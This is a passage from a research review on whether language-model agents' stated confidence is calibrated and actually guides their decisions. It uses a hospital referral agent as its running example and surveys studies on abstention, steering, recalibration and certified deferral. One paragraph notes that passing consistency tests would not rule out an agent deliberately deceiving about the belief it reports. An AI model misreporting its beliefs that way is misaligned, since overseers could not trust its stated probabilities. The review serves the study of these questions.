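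These results conflict with those of Kaddour and colleagues in two ways. Claude's confidence rose during the work in one experiment and fell in the other, and some models judged finished work more accurately than unfinished work. The experiments used different Claude models, tasks and prompts, and the estimates came from the working agent in one and a separate copy of the agent in the other. We therefore can't safely assume that confidence rises or falls during a run, or that an early estimate is generally better than a late one.

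### Good rankings, inflated scores and the length of a run

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, studied agents that shop online, do simulated household tasks or use copies of real websites. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 32% of the shopping tasks. Its confidence at the last step was useful for ranking successes above failures (AUROC 0.86), but far too high to use as a probability. The calibration error was 0.48, which implies average confidence of about 80%. GPT-5.1 was overconfident in every setting, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. The ranking was less consistent, and on the website tasks the same prompt gave an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance.

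Matsnev mainly proposed asking agents for two numbers, one for confidence in the next action and one for how much the user's request leaves open. This separates the first source of uncertainty in the taxonomy from the rest. An agent looking for "a shirt" might be sure it can buy one but unsure which colour the user wants. In tests where half the requests lacked details, the agents used the second number to decide when to ask for clarification. Their F1 score for asking at the right times was on average 0.28 higher than with a single confidence score.

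The extra questions may distract agents from the task. Average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the prompt that asked for both numbers. Matsnev attributes this to the longer prompt, but with about 2,500 runs per prompt, the 1.6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

A more serious problem for evaluators is that a confidence score may only reflect how long a run took. Failing agents often keep trying until they run out of steps. When Matsnev multiplied GPT-5.1's step scores in the household tasks, the product had an AUROC of 0.91. Replacing the scores with random numbers gave 0.92, and 1 divided by the number of steps gave 0.96. Multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller result, so long runs got low scores regardless of the confidence the agent stated.

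(Matsnev's formula takes a root of the product to correct for length, but the results fit the plain product. The random scores had a Brier score of 0.557 on tasks with a success rate of 57.5%, which means that they were nearly all close to zero. With the root, they would have averaged almost 0.4 and scored about 0.28.)

Lin and colleagues found something similar with four models in runs of up to 50 steps. Stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and combining estimates from all stages could hide overconfidence late in a run. Someone testing an agent should report calibration separately for early and late steps, and check whether the confidence score predicts failure better than the step number does.

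### Training confidence on results

A developer can also train an agent to predict how its runs will end. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in text-based environments. The model attempted each task several times and stated its confidence at every step. The main training reward was 1 minus the Brier score of each stated confidence, so the average reward was highest when the confidence equalled the real chance of success. Other terms rewarded success, the correct format and confidence values that were not all at the ends of the scale.

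In the household tasks, four versions of this training raised the AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Task success stayed at about 20%. Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but the model had mostly learned to give low scores. Low scores were usually accurate because failed runs were longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs. A model that always gave 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained versions scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

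Training mainly improved the model's ability to rank different tasks by how likely it was to succeed. In one check before training, the model gave a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, it could partly tell at the first step which tasks it would fail. But among several attempts at the same task, it was no better than before at telling which would succeed. In a second environment, TextWorld, it did get better at this, though only in the early steps. A confidence score that mainly distinguishes between tasks would be less useful for noticing that a particular run has gone wrong.

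Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts success from the model's internal activations. They averaged the activations at the end of each action over a whole run and recalibrated the probe's output. Across three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and three kinds of programming task, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A classifier based on how token probabilities changed during the run scored 0.58 to 0.80, and the probe beat it in eight of nine comparisons. Average token probability alone did much worse (0.45 to 0.70).

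The runs had at most ten turns. The main results don't include the agents' stated confidence, so they don't show how much better a probe is than asking the agent how confident it is.

### From task success to a recommendation about the world

A coding agent that predicts its own success estimates whether its work will pass a test. A referral agent can make no mistakes and still be unsure whether the patient is ill. If the patient's file supports a 30% chance of illness, an agent that reports 30% has succeeded, and it could reasonably be 95% confident that it made no mistakes.

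A faulty run can also produce the right answer, which is much more common when there are only two answers. Let *s* be the chance that the run contains no serious mistake, *a* the accuracy of the answer in that case, and *b* its accuracy otherwise. The chance that the answer is right is

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

With *s* = 0.7, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, the probability of a correct answer is 0.78, so a 70% estimate that the run succeeded would be too low as confidence in the answer. For the same reason, the size of the errors in confidence doesn't carry over from coding. A programming agent can succeed 22% of the time, but a yes-or-no agent at least as good as a coin toss is right at least 50% of the time, so its average confidence can be at most 50 points too high.

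Asking a reviewer to look for mistakes would also have a different effect than it does in coding, where lower confidence always means a lower chance of success. With a yes-or-no answer, lower confidence moves the outcome probability towards 50% from either side. If the prompt lowered every confidence score by 12 points, a "no" at 95% would become a "no" at 83%, and the implied chance of illness would rise from 5% to 17%. At a referral threshold of 10%, that patient would now be referred, even if the reviewer had found no mistakes.

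The overconfidence itself is more likely to carry over, since it appeared in agents that wrote code, shopped and did household tasks, and with several ways of asking. But none of these experiments tested yes-or-no recommendations about patients or comparable cases. A programming agent's developers can also run tests and learn within minutes whether it was right, while a hospital has to wait for diagnoses, so it has fewer results for correcting its agent's scores.

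## Does the stated confidence reflect the judgement behind the recommendation?

An agent that gives two patients the same 30% chance of illness might refer one and not the other. The difference could be random, but if the patients it refers turn out to be ill more often than those it doesn't, its choices reflect information that the 30% left out. A language model produces its probability and its recommendation as separate pieces of text, and the two may not come from the same judgement. Several studies from 2026 tested whether they do.

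### Comparing the number with the choice

Yamin and colleagues derived two conditions that an agent's choices should meet if they are based on its stated probability. The conditions apply to any roughly rational agent, meaning one that favours actions with better expected results but may choose partly at random. They hold however heavily the agent weighs each kind of error, which is useful because nobody knows how heavily a language model weighs a missed case.

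The first condition is that the action adds no information about the patient once the stated probability is known. With *p* for the stated probability, *a* for the action and θ for the patient's state (1 if ill, 0 if healthy), it requires

P(θ = 1 | *p*, *a*) = P(θ = 1 | *p*).

Suppose the referral agent gives 100 patients a 30% chance of illness and refers half of them.

| | Patients | Ill, if the condition holds | Ill, if it fails |
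|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Not referred | 50 | 15 | 10 |

In both cases, 30 of the 100 patients are ill, so the 30% is perfectly calibrated. But in the last column, 40% of the referred patients are ill and only 20% of the others, so the agent's choices give information about which patients are ill that the 30% it reports does not.

A failure can have fairly innocent causes. An agent that estimates the risk at 27% for some patients and 33% for others might write 30% for all and refer only the second group. Random variation in the written number would have a similar effect. An agent might also underestimate the risk for older patients and, separately, consider a missed illness worse in old age. Among patients with the same stated probability, it would then refer more of the older ones, and more of the older ones would be ill. Yamin and colleagues count such a preference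 as part of the belief, because outputs alone can't distinguish the two.

The second condition is that choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. If the only actions are "yes" and "no", the share of "yes" should rise or fall steadily. With a third option, such as deferring to a doctor, the condition is less obvious, because deferrals might rise and then fall. Let *d*ₐ be how much better action *a* is for an ill patient than for a healthy one, and let *q*ₐ(*p*) be how often the agent takes that action when its stated probability is *p*. The average

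Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) *d*ₐ

should then never fall as *p* rises. The values *d*ₐ are unknown, so the researchers check whether any set of values would satisfy the condition.

Passing both tests doesn't prove that the agent holds the belief it reports. An agent that halved every probability before reporting it would pass, because the patients would stay in the same order and its actions would add no information beyond the reported probabilities. An agent that referred fewer patients as its stated probability rose could also pass, because the tests allow for an agent that prefers wrong diagnoses. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as a failure to disprove the report, and note that it wouldn't rule out deliberate deception.

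### Results in four medical settings

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four diagnostic tasks. For heart disease and diabetes, they used real patient records. For children with fever or persistent crying, they used cases from probability models that a paediatric specialist had built. Each task had 200 cases, and the language models processed each case five times. They could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

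The researchers measured failures of the first condition by predicting illness from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the mean squared error.

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
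| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | about 30% | 15.2% |

In the example of the 100 patients, knowing the action would reduce the forecast's error by 4.8%, from 0.21 to 0.20. The averages for GPT-5 and DeepSeek are about that size, and Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair for the averages but not for heart disease, where knowing the action improved the forecast by 10% to 22%. The figures are also imprecise, and the 95% interval was entirely above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

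Conditional mutual information, a more general measure of dependence, was above zero in all 16. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't change this conclusion. A reduction near zero in the table isn't always reassuring. An agent that gave nearly every patient the same diagnosis would score close to zero because its actions would hardly vary.

The models did better on the second condition. Choices clearly shifted in a consistent direction in 9 of the 16 combinations. In 6 others, the data were compatible with no shift between some groups of patients. Only Llama's choices on the fever cases violated the condition.

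A model's stated confidence can guide its choices without obeying the rules of probability. For example, the chance of illness before a test should equal the average of the chances after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. The language models usually broke a rule of this kind by much more than a statistical model fitted to the data did. Language models that did well on the tests of choice didn't necessarily do well on this one.

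The reasons that models give for their choices show a similar mismatch. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested models on choices between two options, such as two drugs described by their efficacy, safety and two other attributes. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, so the choices were systematic. But the attribute that a model named as most important was the one with the most weight in the formula only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the formula, which predicted a fifth of the choices incorrectly.

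### Confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran compared how confident models said they were in their answers with whether they later chose to show the answer to a user or abstain. The ratings measured confidence in an answer rather than the probability of an outcome. Four models without reasoning rated their answers to multiple-choice questions, using ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100. The rating request didn't mention any later decision.

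Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness. With the ten labels, the difference in AUROC ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 across eight combinations of model and dataset. For recalibrated token probabilities, it ranged from −0.06 to +0.14 and was usually close to zero.

The decision prompt urged the model to be careful and warned that some questions had no correct answer. When Kumaran removed this warning, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of the factual questions, down from 72%, but stated confidence still tracked decisions better than it tracked correctness in nearly every combination.

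### Could abstention be a simple cut-off?

Even perfectly calibrated confidence would show this gap if the model applied a cut-off to it. Suppose a model rates 50 answers at 60% and 50 at 90%, and commits only to those above 80%. Its confidence predicts the decision with an AUROC of 1. But 20 of the answers rated 60% are wrong, as are 5 of those rated 90%, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.70. The gap of 0.30 arises because the confidence determines the decision but gives only a probability that the answer is correct.

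Kumaran tested whether stated confidence is just a noisy reading of the same evidence as token probability by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability could linearly predict. The remainder still predicted the decision, though not whether the decision was correct. If stated confidence were just a noisy reading, the remainder would have predicted nothing.

After stated confidence was removed from the token probabilities, the remainder predicted both correctness (median AUROC 0.69) and the decision (0.63). The two remainders predicted the decision about equally well, so the clearest difference between the scores is in how well they predict correctness.

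The control rules out a cut-off explanation in which the rating and the decision each add their own random noise to the same evidence, but not one in which both rely on the same mistaken estimate. Suppose a model has 100 answers, each with a 60% chance of being right and a token probability of 60%. Half of them sound familiar, so the model rates those at 90% and the rest at 40%. If it commits to the answers it rates above 70%, its ratings predict every decision but don't predict which answers are correct. Controlling for token probability changes nothing because it is the same for every answer. The ratings would appear to measure readiness to commit, even though they are mistaken estimates of correctness.

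In several combinations, the remainder of stated confidence was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Kumaran sees this as evidence that stated confidence is not purely an estimate of correctness. But mistaken estimates or fitting a straight line to a curved relationship could also produce this result.

The layout of the prompts may also have contributed. The requests for the rating and the decision both showed the model its earlier answer and began with the same sentence, whereas the token probabilities came from the original question, before the model had answered. This difference could matter, because Kim and Kang found that an answer's token probability depends heavily on the prompt. A fairer comparison would take token probabilities from a prompt laid out like the decision request.

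The pattern also appeared in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120B. On four sets of questions, stated confidence predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 0.16. The control is weaker here because token probabilities are a poor measure of the evidence once a model has reasoned before answering. The models also saw their earlier reasoning when rating the answer and making the decision, so a phrase such as "I'm not sure" in that reasoning could have both lowered the rating and led to abstention.

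Kumaran's results support the conclusion that a model's confidence rating and its later decision share something that often has little to do with whether the answer is right. They don't establish whether that shared part is a readiness to commit or a persistent error in judging correctness. Kumaran doesn't go as far as claiming that stated confidence contains no information about correctness, or that it isn't confidence at all.

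### Evidence from inside the model

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, an earlier paper by Kumaran and others, traced the confidence ratings of Gemma 3 27B to activations just after the model's answer. Kumaran trained two probes on activations from the same position in Gemma 4 31B, where the model had not yet received the decision request. One probe predicted whether the answer was correct, and the other predicted whether the model would later abstain.

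| Position of the activations | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for the later decision |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question, before the options | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Just after the answer | 0.66 | 0.94 |

The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activation. The decision probe's scores also formed two distinct clusters, and the smaller one contained 15.7% of the cases, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained. Gemma 3 27B gave similar AUROCs after the answer, at 0.64 and 0.95.

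The decision should be easier to predict than correctness, because the model's computation produces the decision, whereas correctness depends on facts the model may not have learned. The models also always chose the most probable token, so the question and the answer fully determined the decision. The more informative finding is that a simple probe could already predict the decision from the activations so accurately.

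Kumaran then changed the activations directly, a technique known as steering. He computed the average difference in activations between answers with high and low stated confidence, and removed the part shared with token probability. Pushing Gemma 4's activations towards low confidence during the decision made it abstain more often. Pushing them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. The part specific to token probability also affected abstention. Kumaran didn't repeat the experiment in Gemma 3, where the directions for stated confidence and token probability were too similar to separate.

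These results show that the activations associated with stated confidence can influence decisions. They don't show that the written rating does, and the rating wasn't in the model's input when it made the decision.

### Does confidence cause abstention?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had already used steering to study abstention in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, but they based confidence on token probabilities. They gave Gemma 3 27B questions with four answers and a fifth option to abstain. They then compared its activations when it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and when it preferred it only weakly. On 500 other questions, the model abstained in 28.2% of cases without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

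Steering has a large effect on abstention, but it is less clear that confidence caused it. The researchers derived the steering direction from the difference between the probabilities of answering and abstaining, so steering probably also pushed the model directly towards abstaining. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule for when to abstain. But their measure of the shift in confidence also includes the probability of the abstain option, which largely determines whether the model abstains.

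In the same study, stated confidence helped to predict abstention in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, even after accounting for token probability. However, it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemma's activations just before the answer could predict both measures, but most of the information they contained about one was independent of the other. Stated confidence therefore doesn't seem to be the token probability put into words, which agrees with Kumaran's later results.

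In a final experiment, the models were told to answer only if their confidence was above a stated cut-off, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the cut-off rose, but it was more cautious than the instructions required. For answers with a recalibrated token probability of 80%, it abstained about half the time at a cut-off of only 46%.

Gemma 3 27B largely did not follow the same instructions, abstaining in fewer than 5% of cases until the cut-off reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made the model abstain in every case at a cut-off of 100%. The wording of the prompt can therefore affect whether a model follows a cut-off.

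### When the penalties change

A rational agent should also become more cautious when errors become more costly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by offering models 1 point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining, and deducting λ points for a wrong answer. An agent with confidence *c* expects *c* − (1 − *c*)λ points from answering, so it should answer only if *c* is at least

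λ / (1 + λ).

The cut-off is 50% when λ is 1, 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100. At the highest penalty, an agent that is 95% confident should abstain, because answering would lose it about 4 points on average by its own estimate.

The models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose, and they still answered almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. The table shows results for some of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, with scores adjusted for the size of the penalty.

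| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Score with own decisions | Score with the cut-off enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |

In the last column, the researchers ignored the models' decisions and applied the formula to their stated confidence. All ten models in the full results improved, but their scores were still negative, and a model that never answered would have scored zero. At these penalties, enforcing the cut-off helped mainly by making the models answer less. Wang and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign that the confidence was useful but the models didn't use it, though the improvement doesn't show that their confidence could identify the answers worth giving.

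Stated confidence was also much too high on these questions, with calibration errors from 0.47 to 0.85, so a model that followed it perfectly would still have answered too often.

The experiment can't show whether stated confidence reflects readiness to commit or an estimate of correctness. Readiness to commit might fall as the penalties rise, whereas an estimate of correctness should stay the same. Stated confidence did stay the same, but so did the decisions, so the models may have been as ready to answer at a penalty of 100 as at a penalty of 1.

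### Why the studies seem to disagree

Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence predicts abstention, and Wang and colleagues found that models don't act on their confidence when the penalties change. Both can be true if a model withholds answers below a confidence cut-off that it doesn't adjust to the penalties. Such a model would withhold the same answers at every penalty, and if the cut-off were very low, it would answer nearly everything.

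The prompts probably explain part of the difference. Kumaran and colleagues gave the models the cut-off as a percentage, so the models only had to compare it with their confidence. Wang and colleagues gave the models a penalty, from which they had to work out the cut-off (91% confidence for a loss of 10 points per wrong answer). Kumaran and colleagues also encouraged abstention in one of their prompts by advising that it was better to be safe than sorry. The two studies also used mostly different models and questions, and neither changed these factors one at a time.

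Other evidence suggests that the task matters. When Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts, the models mostly acted as their estimates implied, but they wrote each estimate just before the decision, and the payoffs set an easy cut-off of 50%. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, small models that gave their ratings and decisions in separate formats often declined questions for which they had stated high confidence.

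Yamin and colleagues' results may look more favourable than Kumaran's because the two studies measured different things. Yamin and colleagues' first test checks whether a choice contains information about the truth that the stated number lacks, whereas Kumaran compared how well the number tracks the choice with how well it tracks the truth. In the example of the familiar-sounding answers, the ratings contain no information about correctness, and the decisions add none once the rating is known. The model would therefore pass the first test while showing the same pattern that Kumaran found.

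The models also rated different things. Kumaran's models judged answers they had already given, whereas a model that estimates a patient's chance of illness in a fresh context has no earlier answer that could bias its estimate. Outcome probabilities could therefore be less likely to reflect readiness to commit, but no study compared the two kinds of request on the same cases.

A hospital can apply the first test to its own records by comparing illness rates between referred and unreferred patients who had the same stated probability. It needs a reasonable number of cases at each probability. For example, with 50 patients in each group and illness rates of 40% and 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 38 percentage points.

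## How can a usable probability be obtained?

A hospital can get a probability from its referral agent by asking for one, but it usually has to do more to make the number accurate. The options differ in their requirements and cost.

| Option | Past cases needed | Runs per new case | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the outcome probability, apply the threshold outside | None | 1 | Text |
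| Recalibrate | 50 to several hundred, with results | 1 | Text |
| Measure sampling agreement | None | About 10 | Text |
| Learn agreement from pairs of runs | Several hundred, without results | 1 | Text |
| Normalise over alternatives | None | About 10 | Text, but better with token probabilities |
| Train the model | About 2,000 or more, with results | 1 | Weights |
| Allow "I don't know" | None | 1 | Text |

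### Keeping the costs outside the model

The easiest option is to ask the agent for a probability instead of a recommendation. The hospital gives the agent the patient's file and asks for the probability that the patient has the condition, without mentioning referral or the consequences of errors. The hospital's software then compares that probability with the threshold C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). The agent no longer has to estimate how bad a missed case is, and the hospital can change the threshold without running the agent again.

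The earlier example of 1,000 files shows both the benefit and the risk. The agent gave each answer a confidence of 95% or 60%, which converts to a 95%, 60%, 40% or 5% chance of illness, depending on the answer. The table gives the total harm, counting each false alarm as 1.

| A missed case counts as | Threshold | Harm with the agent's yes or no | Harm with the stated probability and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
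| 9 | 10% | 270 | 245 |
| 4 | 20% | 170 | 220 |
| 1 | 50% | 110 | 110 |

At a threshold of 10%, the hospital also refers the 125 patients with a stated probability of 40%. This finds 15 more ill patients but adds 110 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed case is as bad as 9 false alarms. If a missed case is only as bad as 4 false alarms, the threshold rises to 20% and the hospital still refers these patients. The false alarms then outweigh the benefit, because only 12% of the patients were ill, far below the stated 40%. An outside threshold can therefore do more harm than a bare yes or no if the probabilities are wrong.

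The experiment with penalties for wrong answers gives some support for applying a threshold from outside the model, because enforcing the right cut-off improved the scores of all ten models. But those models were choosing between answering and abstaining, so the result doesn't show how much a hospital would gain from using such a threshold instead of a bare yes or no.

### Recalibrating on past cases

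Platt scaling, a common method of recalibration, fits a smooth curve with two parameters to the past results:

recalibrated probability = σ(*a* × logit(*p*) + *b*),

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and σ is the function that turns a logit back into a probability. The slope *a* stretches or compresses the scores, and *b* moves them all up or down. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite logits, so a developer must first move them slightly inwards. Isotonic regression instead fits the best step function that never falls as the score rises.

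| Stated chance of illness | Patients | Actually ill | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90 | 60 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| 60% | 80 | 20 | 19.4% | 25.0% |
| 40% | 125 | 15 | 10.4% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 705 | 5 | 1.1% | 0.7% |

Here *a* is 0.90 and *b* is −1.79. Isotonic regression reproduces the observed shares because they already rise with the score. If 35 of the patients at 40% had been ill instead of 15, the share in that group (28%) would have been higher than in the group at 60%, and isotonic regression would have merged the two groups at 27%.

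With the isotonic probabilities, the harm for the three cost ratios becomes 245, 170 and 70, never higher than with the agent's own answers. Platt scaling gives the same results except in the middle case, where its probability of 19.4% falls just below the 20% threshold and the harm is 190. These figures slightly overstate how well both methods work, because the methods were fitted and tested on the same files. A hospital should set aside some cases for testing.

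The hospital should recalibrate the probability of the outcome rather than the confidence in the answer. If it pooled the yes and no answers, it would find that 760 of the 795 answers given with 95% confidence were right (96%), and 130 of the 205 given with 60% confidence were right (63%). The confidence would seem to need almost no correction, even though only 67% of the yes answers given with 95% confidence were right.

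The number of past cases needed for recalibration depends on the task. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, used isotonic regression to recalibrate gpt-oss-120B's confidence in its answers to short factual questions. The calibration error was 64 percentage points before recalibration. It fell to 24 points with 10 past cases, 14 with 25 and 6 with 50, and was still 6 with 1,000. A hospital would need more than 50 cases for a rare condition, because 50 files might include only five ill patients.

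### What recalibration cannot add

A strictly increasing map, such as Platt scaling with a positive slope, keeps scores in the same order and so leaves the AUROC unchanged. In the example, the AUROC for ranking patients is 0.92 before and after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression improves the Brier score from 0.081 to 0.053.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested this limit on 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions about school science and common misconceptions, with 200 questions from each set used for recalibration. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly. After Platt scaling, its calibration error was only 0.05, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence was almost useless for identifying wrong answers. No model had an AUROC above 0.66 on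 either set.

Isotonic regression can assign the same probability to different scores. In Shen's data, it reduced an average of 20 distinct scores to 5, which left fewer possible cut-offs. Platt scaling kept all the scores distinct.

Temperature scaling, a simpler method that divides the logit by a constant, failed for a different reason. It can't move a score from above 50% to below it. If a model always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time, its calibration error must exceed 0.5 minus its accuracy. For Gemma 3 1B, which was right on 25.5% of the science questions, this minimum is 0.245. Temperature scaling reduced its error from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling, which can shift all the scores down, reduced it to 0.030.

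### Deferring with a guaranteed error rate

Even a weak score may be good enough to decide which answers a person should check. Shen's procedure searches for the lowest confidence cut-off above which the error rate is very likely to be within a chosen limit. The model answers alone above the cut-off and passes the question to a person below it.

The observed error rate isn't enough for this, because it could be low by luck. Suppose *k* of the *n* past answers above a cut-off were wrong. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the error rate at which *k* or fewer mistakes would occur only 5% of the time. If there were no mistakes, the bound *u* solves

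(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05,

so 29 answers without a mistake are enough to guarantee an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence. An evaluator who tries several cut-offs has more chances to be lucky, so Shen divides the 5% by the number of cut-offs. With 20 of them, the evaluator needs 57 answers without a mistake.

This makes strict limits hard to certify with 200 cases. For a limit of 10% on all 200 answers, at most 12 could be wrong if the evaluator fixed the cut-off in advance, and at most 8 if she chose it from 20. None of Shen's 22 combinations of model and question set passed at 10%, and three passed at 20%:

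| Model and questions | Answered without a person | Error rate on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

A model can meet the limit and still fail to get a guarantee. Gemma 3 12B was wrong on 10.8% of the science questions, so it would have met the 20% limit by answering all of them, but the 200 past cases didn't provide enough evidence to guarantee that.

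The guarantee assumes that new cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the past ones. It no longer holds if the patients, the prompt or the model changes. When Shen applied cut-offs from the science questions to the misconception questions, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

It also covers only the average error rate above the cut-off. Of the 795 answers that the referral agent gave at 95% confidence, 35 (4.4%) were wrong. A hospital could certify these answers at an error limit of 10%, even though a third of the yeses among them were false alarms. The hospital should therefore set separate limits for yeses and noes.

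### Using more runs

A hospital without known diagnoses can run the agent several times on each file and use how often the answers agree as its confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes a way to avoid most of these repeated runs. They run the model only twice on each of several hundred past questions and record whether the two answers agree.

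Many such pairs are informative together, though one pair reveals little about its question. Suppose 100 past answers had similar token probabilities, and a second run agreed with 75 of them. Average agreement for answers with that score is about 75%, though the rate may differ between questions. Isotonic regression fits this relationship across all the scores, and a new case needs only one run. If token probabilities are unavailable or rank answers poorly, a small model can first learn to predict agreement from a numerical representation of the question and response.

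Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on five sets of mathematical and factual questions. The table gives averages over 36 combinations, with 400 past questions for each.

| Method | Results needed | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | No | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probability of the whole response | No | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probability recalibrated on pairs | No | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
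| Learned score, five runs per training question | No | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Agreement over 100 runs per new question | No | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Learned score trained on known results | Yes | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

Learning from pairs removed most of the calibration error, but full sampling ranked the answers much better. A hospital that mainly wants to find wrong answers may therefore still prefer to pay for repeated runs. When the calibration and test questions came from different mathematical datasets, recalibrating the token probabilities increased their calibration error from 0.101 to 0.140.

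Agreement between runs is an unreliable guide to accuracy when a model repeats the same mistake. If every run uses the same outdated blood results or the same false belief from training, all the runs can agree on a wrong answer, and adding more runs won't reveal the error. Zollo and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The calibration error of agreement over 100 runs was 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on factual questions, where a model can more easily hold a stable false belief.

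### Normalising over alternatives

Another use of extra runs is to check whether the model would be equally confident in a different answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin, who found that models tend to accept whatever claim a prompt contains, turned this into a correction called DINCO. The model proposes alternatives to its answer and rates each in a separate prompt. The confidence in the original answer is then divided by the total, unless the total is below 1:

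normalised confidence = *c* / max(1, *c* + Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ).

Here *c*ᵢ is the confidence in alternative *i*. The weight *w*ᵢ is smaller if the alternative repeats another one or doesn't contradict the original answer, as judged by a separate language model. DINCO averages the normalised confidence with sampling agreement.

A yes-or-no question has only one alternative, so the weights are unnecessary. If the agent gives 80% for "ill" and, in a fresh context, 50% for "not ill", the normalised probability of illness is 80 / 130, or 62%. If it gives 95% for both, the result is 50%, and the hospital learns that the original 95% meant very little. The correction can't help if the two probabilities are wrong but add up to 1.

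On trivia questions, DINCO with ten model calls gave Qwen3-8B a calibration error of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.236 and 0.785 for sampling agreement with the same compute. Sampling agreement didn't match DINCO even with 100 samples.

The method performs worse without token probabilities. On harder factual questions, the text-only version gave GPT-4.1 a lower calibration error than sampling agreement did (0.161 versus 0.220), but it ranked answers less well (AUROC 0.605 versus 0.750). The version with token probabilities beat both on each measure (0.089 and 0.786). A hospital whose closed model doesn't provide token probabilities would therefore rank answers better with sampling agreement, at least on questions like these.

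### Training the model to report its confidence

A developer with access to the weights can change how the model states its confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train it with a version of the Brier score. When the model is about to write its confidence, it has a probability *q*ᵢ of writing each number *i* from 0 to 100. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training loss is

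Σ *q*ᵢ (*y* − *i*/100)².

The training loss is the average squared error over all the confidence numbers the model might have written. If answers of a certain kind are right two thirds of the time, the loss is lowest when the model always writes 67 for them. Training therefore only requires knowing whether each answer was right, and no one has to decide what the confidence should have been.

Li and colleagues trained three open models on 2,000 questions that require several steps of reasoning. The table gives averages over that dataset and four others not used in training.

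| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

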